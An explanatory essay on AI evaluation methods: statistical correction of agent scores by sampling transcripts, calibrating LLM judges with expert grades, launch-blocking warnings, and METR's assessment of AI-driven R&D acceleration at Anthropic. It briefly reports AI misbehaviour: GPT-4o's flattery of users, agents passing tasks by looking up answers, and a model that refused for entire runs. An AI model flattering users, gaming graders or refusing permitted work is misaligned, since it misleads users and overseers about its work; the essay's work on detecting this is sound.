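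The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Anonymous peer review would avoid both problems, but it is noisy. Two NeurIPS committees that judged the same submissions disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the acceptances. If each paper had a 5% chance of acceptance, 20 submissions would produce at least one acceptance 64% of the time.

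Showing that agents lack an ability takes much more evidence than showing that they have it. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* bases its findings on five runs, including two pilots and a repeat of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. Even five failures in five independent attempts at the same task would be compatible with a success rate of up to 45%, since $0.55^5 \approx 0.05$. The result is more convincing than this suggests, because the agents' papers were far below the standard for acceptance and the runs went wrong in similar ways. The team spent over a hundred hours on the logs to establish these similarities. They acknowledge that they are known for a particular position on self-improving AI, and they would like people who disagree to join later experiments. They also plan to test newer models.

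The experiment also corrected some expert opinion. Before seeing any results, twelve collaborators gave a median 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about technical trouble expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* lists that prediction as too pessimistic.

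Runs this long are hard to read. *Transect* (2026) presents a tool for reading them and tries it on one of the CRUX research runs, tracing where the agent used its computing budget and how it coordinated its helpers. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) combines scoring with a review of the run. Its agents improve models, algorithms or computing systems, which gives each run a measurable result, and the paper also examines where in the run the agents made or lost progress.

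### From a complaint to a test

Teams often find a problem with one method and measure it with another. After users complained about GPT-4o's flattery, for example, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy. To build such a test, a team can collect the prompts that led to flattery and write down what a good answer to each would be. The test also needs prompts that deserve praise, because if every business idea in it is bad, a model can get full marks by discouraging everyone.

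A test built only from a model's failures exaggerates progress. Suppose a model handles each of 1,000 requests correctly 80% of the time, and a team builds a test from the 200 it got wrong. The model's original score on those 200 is zero, but it would score about 80% if the team ran it again. The team should therefore rerun the old model on the test before crediting a new one with an improvement.

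Short tests can also help explain failures on long tasks. Epoch AI supports CRUX's approach but argues that reasoning benchmarks are still useful, because an agent may fail a long task when it can't reason through a problem along the way. The work of the CRUX research agents suggests one such test, in which evaluators could show a model the results of a small experiment and ask whether they justify abandoning the hypothesis.

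### Correcting a score by reading a sample

Reviewers can use transcripts to correct a score even when they don't have time to read them all. In an invented example, an agent attempts 500 tasks once each, and the grader passes 400 of the runs. A reviewer reads 50 of the passes and finds 8 illegitimate, perhaps because the agent had looked up the answer, so 84% of the passes she read were deserved. She also reads 50 of the failures and finds that 10, or 20%, deserved to pass.

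Let $s$ be the share of runs that passed, and let $g_P$ and $g_F$ be the shares of good work among the passes and failures she read. The corrected rate is

$$\hat\theta = s\,g_P + (1-s)\,g_F = 0.8 \times 0.84 + 0.2 \times 0.20 = 71.2\%$$

The reported 80% was almost nine points too high. With $n_P$ passes and $n_F$ failures in the sample, the standard error of the audit is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s^2\,g_P(1-g_P)}{n_P} + \frac{(1-s)^2\,g_F(1-g_F)}{n_F}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.64 \times 0.1344}{50} + \frac{0.04 \times 0.16}{50}} \approx 4.3\text{ points}$$

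This gives a 95% interval from about 63% to 80%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the passes, because they outnumber the failures four to one. If the reviewer had read 79 passes and 21 failures instead, the standard error would have been 3.7 points for the same amount of reading.

She has to choose both samples at random, because the formula applies the error rates in her samples to the transcripts she didn't read. If she had picked the 50 most suspicious passes, she might have found 20 bad ones and put the corrected rate at 52%, even if nearly all the other passes were fine. She also has to sample both passes and failures. Reading only passes can only lower the score, here to 67.2%, and reading only failures can only raise it, here to 84%. The review of τ-Bench Airline covered only failures.

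A reviewer can still use an LLM judge to help choose which passes to read. Suppose the judge flags 60 of the 400 passes. The reviewer reads all 60 and finds 48 bad ones, then reads a random 50 of the other 340 and finds one. She estimates that $48 + 340/50$, or about 55, of the 400 passes are bad. That is 13.7%, with a standard error of roughly 1.7 points. If she had instead read 110 passes chosen at random from all 400, the standard error would have been about 3.3 points. She needs the random sample of unflagged passes to estimate how many bad ones the judge missed. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro did not include a random sample of the tasks its automatic filter had cleared.

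All of this assumes that the reviewer's verdicts are right. The correction also adds random error, which makes it a poor way to rank models with similar scores. If she audited two models this way, the difference between their corrected rates would have a standard error of about 6 points.

### Using experts to calibrate a grader

Experts can correct an LLM judge in a similar way, by regrading a random sample of the answers it graded. Suppose a judge grades 2,000 answers and accepts 75% of them. Experts regrade 200 and find that it accepted 20 bad answers and rejected 8 good ones. It therefore accepted a net 12 too many, or 6% of the sample, which lowers the acceptance rate from 75% to 69%.

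The standard error is about 2.7 points, compared with 3.3 using the experts' 200 grades alone, so the judge has added as much information as about 100 more expert grades. If its grades had differed from the experts' on only 10 answers, it would have added as much as about 400. When they differ on more than about a fifth of the answers, the corrected estimate is less precise than one based only on the expert grades. GDPval's automatic grader agreed with experts about two-thirds of the time, so its disagreement rate may well be above that threshold.

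The sample that experts review also needs to include both good and bad work. In the CRUX research experiment, the agents' AI reviewer and the human experts rejected the same papers. This agreement doesn't establish that AI reviewers can judge research because, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same result.

### Warnings that can block a launch

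Some evidence should not be averaged with the rest. If a few experienced testers think a model has become manipulative, adding their votes to thousands of A/B comparisons barely changes the average, and their warning is lost. Under its revised launch rules, OpenAI treats such warnings separately and can block a release over qualitative concerns.

A company also needs a way to lift a block on a launch. Someone should try to name the behaviour behind the warning, look for it in a random sample of conversations and build a quick test for it. If they find nothing, the launch can go ahead. Even if only 12% of warnings are right, a delay that would catch the fault is worthwhile whenever a harmful release would do more than about eight times as much harm as the delay.

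### When the methods disagree

A model might lead on benchmarks while developers dislike using it and its transcripts show shortcuts and broken tools. Which evidence should count most depends on what someone wants to know.

Benchmarks and blind votes are the best starting point for ranking models, because they draw on many comparisons and some of their errors affect all models alike. The transcripts matter if one model took far more shortcuts than the others or was affected more by the broken tools. A developer's dislike of a model is weak evidence about the overall ranking, though it may be the best evidence about which model suits her.

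To judge whether the model will be useful, trials on the user's own work should usually outweigh the public score, because the score doesn't measure whether she would accept the patches. Her impressions need checking too, since experienced developers have been wrong about whether AI was saving them time. Instead of relying on memory, she could count how many patches she merges and how many she later has to repair.

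One genuine success is enough to show that a model has an ability, however many low scores it has. The transcript has to show that the success is genuine, meaning that the agent didn't find the answer online and nobody helped with the hard part. If many people still find the model bad at such tasks, their impression is evidence about how often it succeeds or how much effort a success takes.

Ruling out an ability is especially hard. After $n$ failures in $n$ independent attempts, the success rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, so 100 failures are consistent with a 3% success rate. This bound applies only to the prompts, tools and budget tested. Reviewers should also check that the model attempted the task, because UK AISI found a model that refused for whole runs. Agreement between methods is weak evidence if they share a fault. For example, a poor scaffold can make a capable model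 score low, perform badly in a demonstration and produce transcripts full of errors.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses mixed evidence to assess how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees, and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

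METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times that rate. It also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

The public evidence comes largely from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), but other reasonable choices in the analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part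 of the acceleration is probably an artefact.

Outsiders can't settle this, partly because they can't test Anthropic's unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, but argues that including the internal models rules out that explanation.

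Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could accelerate other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence they haven't seen, and that interpretation makes a large difference to the answer.

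There are some reasons for trust. In May 2026, METR found that a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic report provided little evidence about risk, because of problems such as its sample size and framing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of that Anthropic report. The public version stated that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR could read, put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. Both wordings may be accurate, but only a reader of the private version would have known how close the estimate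 was to 2.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) have already acted on METR's conclusion. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they now think that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. The research failures in the CRUX experiment are compatible with this forecast if much of AI progress comes from work whose success a program can measure. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and the CRUX agents did the engineering well but failed at deciding which ideas to pursue and when a result was good enough. The CRUX team expects measurable work to bring faster progress on narrow tasks but not an explosion. Neither the index nor two rejected papers can show whether that is right.

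### Publishing the transcripts

Kapoor and colleagues want evaluators to release their logs, and they released those of the App Store run so that others could look for behaviour they had missed. The leaderboards of SWE-bench, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench have also begun publishing logs with their scores, according to Kirgis and colleagues' paper on log analysis. The paper's proposals include shared infrastructure to make such analysis cheaper and norms that discourage evaluators from skipping it. Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, argue more broadly that keeping methods, code and data private makes an evaluation harder for others to scrutinise or build on.

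One objection to publishing transcripts is that they can contaminate later tests. A transcript contains the task, and a successful one usually contains a solution, so later models could train on it or find it online. The questions in the CRUX research experiment were a good test because the human papers were unpublished, but for the same reason the team had to withhold the detailed logs for the paper that was still not public.

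Privacy is a bigger problem for real-world tasks than for benchmarks. An agent with an email account and a developer account may leave messages, names and passwords in its logs. Someone has to remove them, but a careless edit can also remove details a reviewer needs to understand the run.

Companies also object that transcripts reveal trade secrets, including reasoning text and internal research data that could help competitors catch up. The concern is reasonable, but a company could also use it as an excuse to hide embarrassing results. METR's arrangement with Anthropic limits this because METR can disclose whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

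Checking a score doesn't require publishing every transcript. In the invented example, reading 100 of the 500 transcripts was enough to show that the score was probably too high. A developer could give an outside auditor a complete list of its runs, then let the auditor draw a random sample and read those transcripts, including the full reasoning text, on the company's premises. The auditor would publish the number of undeserved passes and failures but not the transcripts. The developer must not choose the sample, and must list every run before it knows which ones the auditor will read. Once the benchmark's makers retire it, leaked answers would do little harm, so the developer could publish the full transcripts after removing private details.
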